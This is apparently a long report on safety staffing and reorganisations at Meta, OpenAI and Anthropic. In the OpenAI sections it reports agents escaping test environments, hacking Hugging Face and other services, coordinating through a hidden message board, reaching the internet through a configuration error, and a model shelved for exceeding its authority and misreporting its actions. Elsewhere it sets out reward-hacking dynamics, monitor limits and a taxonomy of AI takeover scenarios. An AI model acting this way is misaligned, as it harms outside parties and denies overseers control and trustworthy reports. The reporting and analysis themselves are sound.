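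Both men fear a single owner of superintelligence, but they disagree about how to prevent one. The paper relies on governments to deter one another and guard the most dangerous models, whereas Zuckerberg wants to spread superintelligence as widely as possible and regards open source as a protection. Meta's recent open releases do not yet put these positions in conflict. Muse Glimmer, which it released in August, is small enough to run on a personal computer, and the paper was not mainly about keeping models of that size from the public.

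Meta did not hire Wang as safety staff, so his case is not direct evidence of how it treats safety researchers. But his published warning about superintelligence did not keep him from the company's most senior AI job. After the 2025 reorganisation, LeCun, the company's most outspoken sceptic of extreme risks, reported to Wang, who had co-written a plan for surviving superintelligence.

### Research and risk reviews in 2025

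While Wang was building his lab, older parts of Meta were shrinking. In April 2025 Fortune reported that some insiders thought FAIR was "dying a slow death" as money and attention moved to teams that built products. LeCun replied that the lab was returning to long-term research and called this "a new beginning". In May CNBC reported that Meta, like its rivals, was putting products ahead of research. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI organisation, including jobs at FAIR, but spared the new group that trained its most advanced models. Wang told staff that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to reach a decision.

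These are cuts to research, and most people at FAIR were not safety staff. A May 2025 NPR report bears more directly on safety. According to internal documents, Meta planned to automate up to 90% of the reviews in which employees check new features for risks to privacy and society, and was considering automating reviews in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system. Meta answered that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and that people would still handle "novel and complex issues".

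Meta's reply is plausible for minor changes, such as the colour of a button. But somebody has to decide which changes are low-risk, and under the plan the team that wants to ship a feature is the first to describe it. On this evidence, Meta was deprioritising safety in one sense, by removing human reviewers' time and authority from many product decisions. It was not ending all safety work, and within a year it was recruiting people to do it.

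### The people Meta recruited for safety

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, holds the lab's best-known alignment job and also came from Scale. There she worked with Hendrycks's center on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of AI models' expert knowledge. Her most widely read statement about AI going wrong is a post on X about how OpenClaw, the open-source agent on which Meta modelled Muse, deleted some of her data against her wishes. The incident is embarrassing for a director of alignment, but her post does not conflict with anything Meta believes. It is unclear whom she reports to.

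In June 2026 the lab added three founders of Virtue AI, a security startup, along with members of their team. An internal memo explained that keeping products "safe, reliable, and trustworthy" was foundational for a company shipping AI to billions of people, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). Virtue sold tools for automated red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), for guardrails that work while a model is in use, and for managing AI inside companies. The three founders are all academics:

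- Dawn Song, a professor at Berkeley, became a vice-president of AI research and reported to Nat Friedman, an executive at the lab. She signed the 2023 statement on extinction. In 2024 she was one of the authors, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, of an article in *Science* warning that people might lose control of AI for good.
- Bo Li also reported to Friedman. She led a 2023 study, *DecodingTrust*, with Song and Koyejo among her colleagues, which tested OpenAI's models for bias, leaks of private data and vulnerability to manipulation.
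- Sanmi Koyejo, of Stanford, reported to Rob Fergus, the head of FAIR. He helped write a 2023 paper arguing that many of the sudden jumps in ability that people see in larger models come from the way researchers score them.

Li's work suits a company that wants its agents to withstand attack, and nothing in it contradicts Zuckerberg. Koyejo's paper, if anything, lends some support to people who doubt that dangerous abilities will appear without warning. Meta appears to have hired both researchers for specialist skills that its products needed.

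Song is the best test case because her warnings were public and easy to find before Meta hired her. The *Science* article also called for governments to be ready to halt development if a model showed worrying abilities, and for companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. The first demand conflicts with what Zuckerberg wrote about delay in August. On other subjects, Song sounded much like him. Hale (2026) reported in *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* that, soon after joining, she said the goal of AI "is not to replace humans".

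Her appointment shows that Meta has hired at least one person who takes the risk of extinction from AI seriously. Whether Meta rejected her view depends on which view is meant, because it accepted her concern about extinction more readily than her proposed remedy. It also hired her to work on security, where that disagreement did not have to come up, since protecting users' agents from hackers is worthwhile whether or not one expects AI to cause extinction.

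### The team's departure

On 2 October 2026 Meta confirmed that it was letting the Virtue hires go. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, told Gold (2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*), "Unfortunately, the arrangement didn't work out as planned." He blamed clashing work styles and said the lab remained focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk.

Four days earlier, 22 researchers, again including Hinton and Bengio, had published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* They warned that AI systems which build their own successors might compress years of progress into months. In the extreme case, people could lose control and die out, according to a South Korean newspaper report that lists Meta among the companies whose researchers took part (최, 2026, *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대…“지능 폭발 땐 인류 멸망”*). The group wanted governments to make labs report how much of their research they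 had automated, place independent monitors inside the labs, and have the power to stop work that failed safety standards. SBS names Song as a co-author.

The two events may be connected. The paper called for the outside control that Zuckerberg had been resisting all month, and it treated self-improving AI as an emergency while he was planning to devote some of Meta's computing power to it. A senior employee who put her name to the paper was contradicting her chief executive on an issue he had just taken up.

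But the only public evidence for that explanation is the timing, which is weak evidence. Meta let go the group it had hired from Virtue, and a quarrel over Song's paper would not explain why Li and Koyejo had to leave as well. Companies usually need more than four days to decide to dismiss a whole team and arrange it. Hiring a startup's founders without buying the startup can also fail for ordinary reasons, such as a dispute over who sets priorities, and three professors used to running their own laboratories might well have clashed with a company trying to move quickly. However, "clashing work styles" could also describe a disagreement about safety. A message from a manager complaining about the paper, or an account from one of the three founders, would be much better evidence.

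## OpenAI: safety posts created, merged and refilled

OpenAI's leaders have talked about extreme risk much more readily than Meta's, but since 2023 the company has set up several safety teams, broken up most of them and moved their work to other departments.

### Superalignment and its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, whose job was to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that July. Alignment researchers learn mostly by training and experimenting on models, so they compete for chips with the teams that build products.

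The promise was smaller than it sounded because the team's 20% share was based on the chips OpenAI had in July 2023. Suppose it had 100,000 then, which would make the team's share 20,000. If the company had a million chips by 2027, those 20,000 would be only 2% of the total. The announcement also left open whether the team would get its full share from the start or most of it near the end of the four years.

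Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never got what OpenAI had promised, and *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* repeats this. Fortune relied on unnamed sources, but Leike supported their account under his own name. He resigned in May 2024, within hours of Sutskever, and wrote a few days later that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. He also made his better-known complaint about safety and products. Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

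Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left* includes a timeline showing that the team dissolved when Leike left. OpenAI said it was integrating the group into its wider research. Spreading alignment researchers across a company can be sensible, but it also left no team to claim the rest of the 20%.

Other safety researchers were leaving too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had once worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks), and that only about 16 were left by August. He thought people were "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products, but OpenAI had also dismissed the Superalignment researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that spring. Kokotajlo was a critic counting from outside, but a small error in his figures would not explain the decline. If he and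 Fortune's sources were right, OpenAI was giving this work lower priority in both staff and resources.

### Preparedness, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Superalignment was one of three teams that replaced OpenAI's trust and safety department in 2023. The other two were Safety Systems, which worked on releasing models safely, and Preparedness, which assessed how dangerous they were. The department's head, Dave Willner, had stepped down in July, and OpenAI gave up looking for a successor, according to techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023).

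Aleksander Madry, a professor at MIT, led OpenAI's Preparedness team. In December 2023 OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which sorts models by how much harm their abilities could do. In July 2024 the company moved Madry to a job on AI reasoning. Altman said Madry was starting an important research project and others would take over Preparedness as part of unifying the company's safety work. Safety remained a related part of his new job, according to *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025). Other researchers left the team soon afterwards, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had taken over from Madry, gave up the role in spring 2025.

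OpenAI dissolved two more teams in the meantime:

- AGI Readiness advised the company on whether it, and the world, could cope with AGI. Miles Brundage, who led this work, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years, and OpenAI divided his team among other departments. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" and gave limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. OpenAI said it supported his move to independent research, which explains why he left but not why the team had to end.
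- Mission Alignment promoted OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Altman put Joshua Achiam in charge of it in September 2024. OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026, moved its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. A spokesperson called this a routine reorganisation. Achiam resigned that July.

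These two cases differ, though both involve a dissolved team. Mission Alignment's seven members explained the company's mission, while Superalignment's researchers studied how to control a model, though Gizmodo treats the former as the latter's apparent successor. OpenAI probably lost little technical research by ending Mission Alignment. Brundage's case is more relevant to contrary public views, because he said that OpenAI was unready and that it restricted what he could publish. He also told colleagues that it remained an exciting place to work.

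### The $555,000 job

By December 2025 OpenAI was looking for a head of preparedness again, offering up to $555,000 a year plus equity. Altman warned applicants that the job would be stressful and that they would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately".

Altman described three main tasks for the new head: helping network defenders use OpenAI's strongest models while keeping those models from attackers, working out how to release biological capabilities safely, and finding reasons to be confident that the company could safely run self-improving systems. He also mentioned chatbots' effect on users' mental health. At the time, OpenAI faced several lawsuits over users' deaths and had just warned that its next models might pose a "high" cybersecurity risk. The company therefore had pressing reasons to fill the post, whatever its leaders thought about the risk of extinction.

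In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had spent about nine months on Anthropic's technical staff. Before that he was a product manager at Google DeepMind, where he worked on artificially generated training data for the Gemini models, according to Mint. Altman explained the appointment by saying OpenAI would soon be working with "extremely powerful models" and needed safeguards to match. He said he would sleep better that night and that he expected Scandinaro to help make changes "across our entire company".

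Scandinaro announced the move with his warning about "extreme and even irrecoverable harm", and said there was little time to prepare. His warning matched what OpenAI's leaders were saying. Altman referred to "severe risks" in his own announcement. In September the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution and for wider intervention to keep increasingly capable machines under human control, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Sounds the Alarm on AI* (2026).

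Scandinaro published his statement when he took the job, so it cannot show that OpenAI hired him despite something he had already said in public. His time at Anthropic does not amount to criticism of OpenAI either, even though people who had left OpenAI partly over safety founded Anthropic. His appointment shows that OpenAI will give a senior post to someone who speaks openly about extreme risk. It would be a better test of tolerance if OpenAI had hired him after he had publicly accused it of neglecting that risk, as Leike did.

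### Safety joins research

On 10 July 2026 Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was leaving. He had joined the company in 2021 and succeeded Lilian Weng in the post in 2024. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, under Glaese. Glaese reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, an article in the little-known newsletter aidatumpoint.

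Chen said this was because OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them sooner, which made safety work harder to coordinate. There is a good argument for putting safety staff closer to training. If they first see a model when it is nearly finished, they can add filters or ask for a delay, but they cannot easily change what it has learned.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and gets a reward for doing them well. If the grading looks only at whether the agent finished, an agent that breaks through a security restriction gets the same reward as one that asks for permission, so it learns to break through. The people who design the grading can prevent that. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) credits more careful grading, along with changes to earlier stages of training, for making Astra, the model it released as GPT-6, respect restrictions better than its predecessor. But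 OpenAI calls this improvement the result of "long-running" work, which must have started before the merger. Astra is therefore evidence that safety staff should help to shape training, but not that they need to share a boss with the researchers who make models more capable.

When safety and research managers share a boss, their disagreements can be settled without reaching the chief executive. Suppose a safety manager wants three more weeks of testing and a research manager wants to move on. If they answer to different executives, the dispute may reach the chief executive, who has to choose openly between them. If both answer to Glaese, she can settle it herself, and she reports to the executive responsible for research. This is less worrying while Glaese holds the post, because she was already head of alignment. But her successor may have spent a whole career making models more capable.

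It is unclear how much independence OpenAI gave up. According to Stan, this was the second time in less than two years that the company had put its safety organisation under a research leader. Gizmodo notes that no direct evidence links Heidecke's departure to any plan to cut back safety checks to speed up releases. He may have left for personal reasons.

More people left around the same time. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team, quit in October and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI labs should be run like nuclear plants. An unnamed source quoted by Axios saw the wider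 executive departures as a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Sales and operations executives were leaving too, so the safety exits partly reflected upheaval across the company before it sold shares to the public.

Preparedness changed again at the end of July. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team and given senior people in existing teams separate responsibility for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson told The Next Web that the team still existed and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The two accounts disagree more about whether the team was disbanded than about who does the work. One advantage of the new arrangement, according to The Next Web, is that people who assess a danger now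 sit beside the engineers who can fix it. The disadvantage is that no single team may see all of a model's dangers together.

After about five months running Preparedness, Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI but moved to studying AI that improves itself. Self-improvement was one of the three tasks Altman had set for the Preparedness job, and perhaps the hardest, so the move need not be a demotion. Still, Altman had hired him to help change the whole company, and a job on one risk is much narrower. OpenAI did not name a new head of Preparedness in its denial.

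### The attack on Hugging Face and the August pause

Events in the following months give some idea of what safety staff could still change. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI later reported that on 20 July it had traced the attack to its own agents.

According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI staff told a security conference on 5 August that the agents had cooperated for months, leaving notes on a messaging board that employees didn't know about. The safety staff had therefore missed the danger while it was growing. They may have been unable to see it, since OpenAI said it had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads". It is not clear who chose those workloads.

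In early August, OpenAI's own evaluations of Astra showed a large jump in its ability to hack. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its framework. A model reaches that level if it can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build ways to exploit them without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

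On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused some training for two weeks, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold. Forlini reports that OpenAI had never paused development over safety before. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, it wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had paused after the Hugging Face incident to strengthen the isolation of its training systems, its network controls and its monitoring. The second explanation is easier to believe, because the agents had got past these kinds of defences in July.

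The safety framework probably mattered too. According to Forlini, it had already committed OpenAI to pause development if a model reached the Critical level. The first version dates from Madry's time at Preparedness, so a rule from that period may have helped stop work on a model two years after OpenAI moved him to another job. Counting who holds which post in a given month would miss this kind of influence.

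Under the rule, OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to continue. It restarted the large training run on 28 August and began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning. OpenAI had done a lot of work on the model by then. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the launch that safety "has to become our top priority", according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.

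OpenAI did not say who had ordered the August pause, but it did announce a new power to stop training. Automated monitors must now alert the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If those teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run or test immediately. The rule gives these teams real authority, and it rightly places the burden of proof on anyone who wants training to continue.

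This right is narrow, though. Safety staff share it with two other teams, it covers only runs that set off an alarm, and it gives them no say over releases. The monitors also rely partly on the reasoning a model writes out as it works, which does not always reveal its aims. Three safety researchers had warned colleagues that new model designs could make this kind of oversight harder. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI dismissed all three in autumn 2026, saying they had mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute.

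### Eleven days in September

The new safeguards failed within weeks, when a research model exploited a configuration error in September and gained limited internet access. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models for 11 days, resuming on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This pause was shorter than the one in August but broader, because it also stopped evaluations and much internal use of those models.

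This time the trigger came from inside the company, although incidents over the summer had already shown how much damage an escaped agent could do. OpenAI said it had contained the model but did not say whether a safety employee, a security engineer or an automated monitor noticed the breach first.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software the company used, moved from one system to another and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and reported that it had found no easy way for agents to get online while hiding their activity from its monitors. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI safety, said they had discovered several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After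 Cyber Incidents*. OpenAI resumed training its models without internet access.

The search was worth the delay because it found routes that real agents could have used. It also showed how much safety and security staff had not known about their own systems. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the company's own tests had found the problem, which was that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised task and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done.

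Jain explained that training has to balance laziness against overreach. Suppose somebody asks an agent to update a web page and the agent finds that it lacks permission. A lazy agent gives up at once, while an overreaching one looks for another employee's password and logs in with it. In the statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Jain said that GPT-6.1 was less lazy than the earlier model but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done.

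Shelving the model was a setback for OpenAI, which had planned to put it into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. OpenAI confirmed the decision a day before its annual developer conference, an occasion for announcing new products. But customers do not want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, as Meta did when it delayed Muse.

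Jain explained the decision in public, which suggests that safety staff had a part in it. But OpenAI did not say whether Jain made the decision, recommended it or only announced it. Under the company's framework, the chief executive or someone he names has the final say, so if Altman followed a recommendation from Jain's team, the team had influence but no veto. An internal memo would settle the matter if it recorded what the team advised and whether a senior executive first argued for releasing the model.

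OpenAI also made the decision under heavy outside pressure. Its agents had entered American government websites and an Australian health statistics portal without permission, and it apologised for its handling of the Australian case on the day it confirmed that it had shelved the model. Altman had called for slower AI development earlier that month. It would have been very hard to defend releasing a model that was more deceptive in the company's own tests. A year earlier, OpenAI might have responded to the same results by adding a few safeguards and launching on schedule.

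On the same day, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, published tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale. In simulations, Astra spontaneously carried out cyberattacks much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026). In earlier tests, OpenAI's staff had set traps to see whether a model would attack surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of those tests and Astra in none. The two sets of tests used different tasks, so both results may be accurate. But the British results are a reason to doubt that OpenAI's tests could support its broad claim that Astra was its "most aligned model to date", and even safety staff with a veto can only stop the problems that their tests reveal.

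OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 internally. Most of the year's incidents happened during internal testing, so withholding the model from the public did not remove the danger that it might escape.

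## Jacob Tsimerman's planned move to OpenAI

In July 2026, the month Heidecke left OpenAI, the University of Toronto mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced that he would join the company's safety team. In September, he co-founded an independent institute instead. He had published a paper on the ways AI could kill everyone a year before the announcement, so unlike Scandinaro, he had made his fear public before OpenAI recruited him.

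### A sceptic who changed his mind

Tsimerman is 38 and helped prove the André-Oort conjecture, a long-standing problem in number theory. For most of his career he doubted that AI would ever have anything like intuition or creativity, according to a Wall Street Journal profile that the Israeli newspaper Globes published in Hebrew. He changed his mind in 2022, after trying ChatGPT. He thought that if it could talk about chocolate and write a poem, it could learn to talk about mathematics and write equations.

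He then pressed other mathematicians to say what would convince them. When Peter Sarnak, his doctoral advisor, remarked that AI's success at olympiad problems revealed more about the competitions than about the machines, Tsimerman asked him, "When would you change your mind?" Gamburd (2026) recounts the exchange in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*. Tsimerman also stopped taking graduate students who were not engaging with AI, because he was unsure about the future of mathematics.

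### The paper on omnicide

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe ways AI could lead to omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans. Andrew Critch works at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley. They wrote the paper because people who hear that AI might cause extinction often ask, "But how?" They also thought raising such scenarios in a policy debate can seem eccentric even when everyone present privately finds them plausible.

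They first ask whether anyone intended to kill. If nobody did, the omnicide is unintentional. If somebody did, they ask whether the intention belonged to a state, an institution, an individual or an AI system. An intention to kill some people is enough if nearly everyone dies as a result, much as the law can treat a bystander's death as murder when the killer was aiming at someone else. Each of the five categories has its own story:

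- Unintentional. Robots become workers, then legal persons and voters, until people are a minority of both consumers and the electorate. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. Machines kill some violent protesters, but most people die of hunger and other side effects of an economy that no longer needs them.
- States. Countries automate their industries, trade less and trust one another less. They let fleets of drones guard their borders and program the drones to strike back when an enemy crosses a line. One counterattack crosses another line and sets off the next, while leaders who try to stop the process look weak. The war that follows kills almost everyone.
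- Institutions. Robotics companies learn to supply and defend themselves without the rest of the economy. One of them attacks a foreign country without permission, its own government responds with force, and fighting spreads to other companies. A desperate company releases a deadly pathogen, hoping to bargain with a vaccine that only it holds. The bargaining fails.
- Individuals. Cheap simulations of the real world become popular, and people compete online to stage the worst atrocities in them. A few groups that truly want humanity dead rehearse an attack there with AI assistants until it works, and then carry it out.
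- AI. Society confines AGI to special facilities but lets narrower systems act freely. One of these, which makes content for a social media company, has picked up a wish to survive from imitating people. It bribes and frightens an employee into handing over a copy of an AGI. Together the two systems seize the internet and many robots, win a war with the help of human allies, and eventually use the remaining people as raw material.

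The categories cover every possible case only because Critch and Tsimerman define them by whether anyone intended to kill. Neither author estimates how likely any of the stories is. Detail can also make a story seem more probable than it is, even though each extra event it requires makes it less likely. A reader could therefore accept all five categories and still think extinction very improbable.

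The paper makes almost no recommendations. Critch and Tsimerman believe that solutions exist, but they point out that any means of preventing omnicide gives someone power, and they leave the question of who should have it to politics. They hope that discussing the scenarios in public will build support for prevention, and that prevention won't require giving up the benefits of AI or severely limiting people's freedom.

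So in the paper, Critch and Tsimerman neither ask for a pause nor accuse an existing company. The story about robotics companies comes closest to attacking the industry, and its villains are fictional. They also remark dryly that they have written little about AI's benefits because they expect AI companies' advertisements to cover them thoroughly.

### The announcement in Philadelphia

Tsimerman received the Fields Medal, often called the Nobel Prize of mathematics, on 23 July 2026 at a congress in Philadelphia. When asked afterwards what he planned to do next, he said, "I'll be starting a position at OpenAI" (Cohen, 2026, *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI*).

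The next day he said he was using the attention to "direct people into AI safety" as much as he could. He also expected AI to become "robustly superhuman" very soon at the work of professional mathematicians, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Yu Deng, another medallist, disagreed and predicted that AI would help mathematicians rather than replace them.

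According to BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, Tsimerman told the Toronto Star that no question today mattered more than AI safety, and that he could do the most about it from inside a machine learning lab. 80,000 Hours makes a similar argument, citing access to models and computing power. Tsimerman was taking leave from his university, and he told the Journal he did not know how long he would be at OpenAI. TOE, a podcast that interviewed him ten days after the medal, described the move as temporary and said he was grieving as he made it.

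Tsimerman wanted to bring the methods of mathematical proof to AI safety. One of his questions was how to prove that an AI system is not secretly plotting to destroy humanity. This is very ambitious because a proof needs an exact statement, and it is hard to define plotting in terms of the billions of numbers in a neural network. If the definition is slightly wrong, even a valid proof could fail to rule out plotting.

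A second difficulty became visible on 8 September, when OpenAI announced a proof about the equations that describe fluids. About ten thousand software agents had produced it in 88 hours, and a program that checks proofs had accepted it. Gamburd wrote soon afterwards that, as far as anyone had said publicly, no human had read all 166 pages. He objects that a check by software establishes that a theorem is true without helping anyone understand why. For safety, a proof that nobody understands might still be enough if people understood exactly what it proved.

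Kai Chen, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, welcomed the appointment. He told the Journal that as AI systems become more capable, keeping them safe will take exceptional researchers and new ways of thinking. His comment was general, and he is the only OpenAI researcher whose welcome appears in the profile. Luca Ambrogioni, a professor of machine learning, was less impressed. "It's like hiring Lionel Messi as project manager," he wrote on X. His joke expresses a reasonable doubt that a gift for number theory will be of much use in studying neural networks.

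Tsimerman has partly answered that doubt. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* quotes him as saying in September, "We don't have the right ideas yet to make a safe superintelligence," and adding that mathematicians are comfortable working on problems whose answers nobody knows. His remark is also a serious criticism of current safety practice, since the labs are trying to build superintelligence anyway, but he directed it at the state of the science rather than at OpenAI.

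### How much the offer proves

The case is good evidence for the narrow claim that OpenAI will offer a job to someone who has already written publicly that they fear human extinction. The paper had been public for a year when Tsimerman announced the job, and anyone at OpenAI who looked up his recent work would have found it.

Tsimerman's planned move is weaker evidence that OpenAI hires people whose views it rejects. Altman had endorsed the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk, so he and Tsimerman publicly agreed that the danger was real. They might have disagreed about what to do, but the paper left that out.

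Tsimerman came closer to a contrary view after announcing the job. On 28 July he wrote on X that he was happy to see an open letter in which employees of frontier labs called for the United States to build the means to pause or slow AI development. This was about six weeks before Altman publicly agreed that the industry needed to control its pace. Tsimerman was still explaining his move to OpenAI several days after the post, so it did not immediately end the plan. However, he already had the offer when he wrote it, so the post can't show whether OpenAI would have recruited a known supporter of a slowdown.

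Tsimerman's fame limits what his case shows about how OpenAI would treat other applicants. The medal alone may not explain the offer, because he announced the job on the day he received the medal, and he and OpenAI must have been in contact before then. But he was already famous, having won two gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad while at school and become the youngest professor of mathematics in his university's history. OpenAI might have treated a graduate student who had written the same paper, but had no famous theorem, quite differently.

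Tsimerman had also praised OpenAI's work. In May, one of its models disproved a geometry conjecture that he had once tried to settle, and he called the result "a really impressive piece of work" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*). A candidate who had called the company reckless by name, or a mathematician who couldn't help with anything it wanted, would be a much harder test of whether OpenAI hires people whose views it rejects. The company was putting a lot of effort into AI that does mathematics, and it could have valued Tsimerman's advice on that whatever it thought of his fears.

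The offer also doesn't show how much influence he would have had. Cohen describes the job as a researcher's and doesn't mention any say over releases. Like Hendrycks at xAI, Tsimerman had another job to return to, which would have made it easier to object and leave.

### The institute he founded instead

By 8 September, Tsimerman planned instead to be scientific director of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), a nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area that he had founded with Critch.

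Several reports suggest that Tsimerman works or worked at OpenAI. According to Cohen's headline, he "just took a job" there; according to the headline in Globes, he joined; and Hemmadi writes that he took leave to work on safety at the company. The first two reports appeared before MAISI's launch and are out of date. In *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, the introduction to an interview with him in the Süddeutsche Zeitung, Jackson reports that Tsimerman announced the OpenAI job and then founded MAISI "instead".

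It is unclear whether Tsimerman ever started work at OpenAI. In the statement Cohen quotes, he said he was about to start the job. The institute launched only about five weeks after the podcast interview, though that would have been long enough for him to start and leave. A dated statement from Tsimerman or OpenAI about whether he started would settle the matter. Until then, the safest description is that he accepted a job at OpenAI but either never started or did not stay.

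His reasons are also unclear, since neither Hemmadi nor Be Giant explains the change. BetaKit had reported by 31 July that OpenAI's agents had hacked outside organisations, and he was still defending the move in early August, so the attacks may not have made him lose confidence in the company. According to Jackson, he also wrote on X that MAISI would work with OpenAI and other labs and safety organisations.

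MAISI's first $10 million came from Coefficient Giving, an American grant-maker formerly known as Open Philanthropy, and the institute is looking for more donors. It aims to develop "precise, robust, and reusable methods" for quantifying the risks of AI. Up to 30 mathematics professors will spend a semester in the Bay Area, where they can learn from the people who build the most advanced models. Jackson says the institute is also recruiting theorists from computer science, physics and other fields. The first full research semester begins in January 2027, so the institute has had little time to produce results.

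MAISI will run much like a university mathematics department, with seminars, working groups and guest lectures, but it will publish some of its ideas as lecture notes or blog posts when peer review would take too long. Tsimerman said MAISI would be "thrilled to be scooped" if somebody else solved the problem first. This is a big change for him, since he loves above all to solve hard problems before anyone else does, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026).

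Be Giant describes the institute as unaffiliated with any company, and its known funding comes from a charity. Its researchers should therefore find it easier to criticise OpenAI than OpenAI's employees do. Some of their theoretical work won't need a lab's resources, but testing it on the most advanced systems may require unreleased models, computing power and technical details that only the labs have. The public reports of the partnership don't say whether OpenAI will provide these, or whether it could stop the institute from publishing its findings.

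## Anthropic: recruits who object to building frontier AI

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company has long promoted itself as more safety-minded than the other leading labs, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also fears that AI could cause human extinction, so applicants disagree with the company only if they think it should not build frontier models or should build them more slowly.

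### Critics of a rival

Jan Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, the same month he left OpenAI and accused it of putting products before safety. At Anthropic he continued the kind of research his Superalignment team had done at OpenAI. His complaint may have helped him get hired. The two companies compete for researchers and customers, and a senior researcher who leaves OpenAI and says it neglects safety is good publicity for Anthropic.

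A manager could also have seen Leike as a risk, because someone who has denounced one employer may denounce the next. Anthropic accepted that risk to hire someone who had co-led one of the best-known alignment teams in the field. A junior researcher with the same complaint might never have got an interview. Leike's case suggests that criticising OpenAI doesn't hurt a senior candidate's chances at Anthropic, but it is weak evidence about other candidates.

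Andrea Vallone left OpenAI in January 2026 to work under Leike at Anthropic. In three years at OpenAI, she had contributed to GPT-4, GPT-5 and the company's reasoning models. The Decoder reports criticism of OpenAI only from Leike. Vallone studied how models should treat distressed users while the Senate was holding hearings on the subject, and she may have had complaints about how OpenAI handled it, but that is a guess. Her appointment shows that Anthropic recruits safety specialists from OpenAI, but not that it recruits critics.

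### Carlsmith's objections to his new employer

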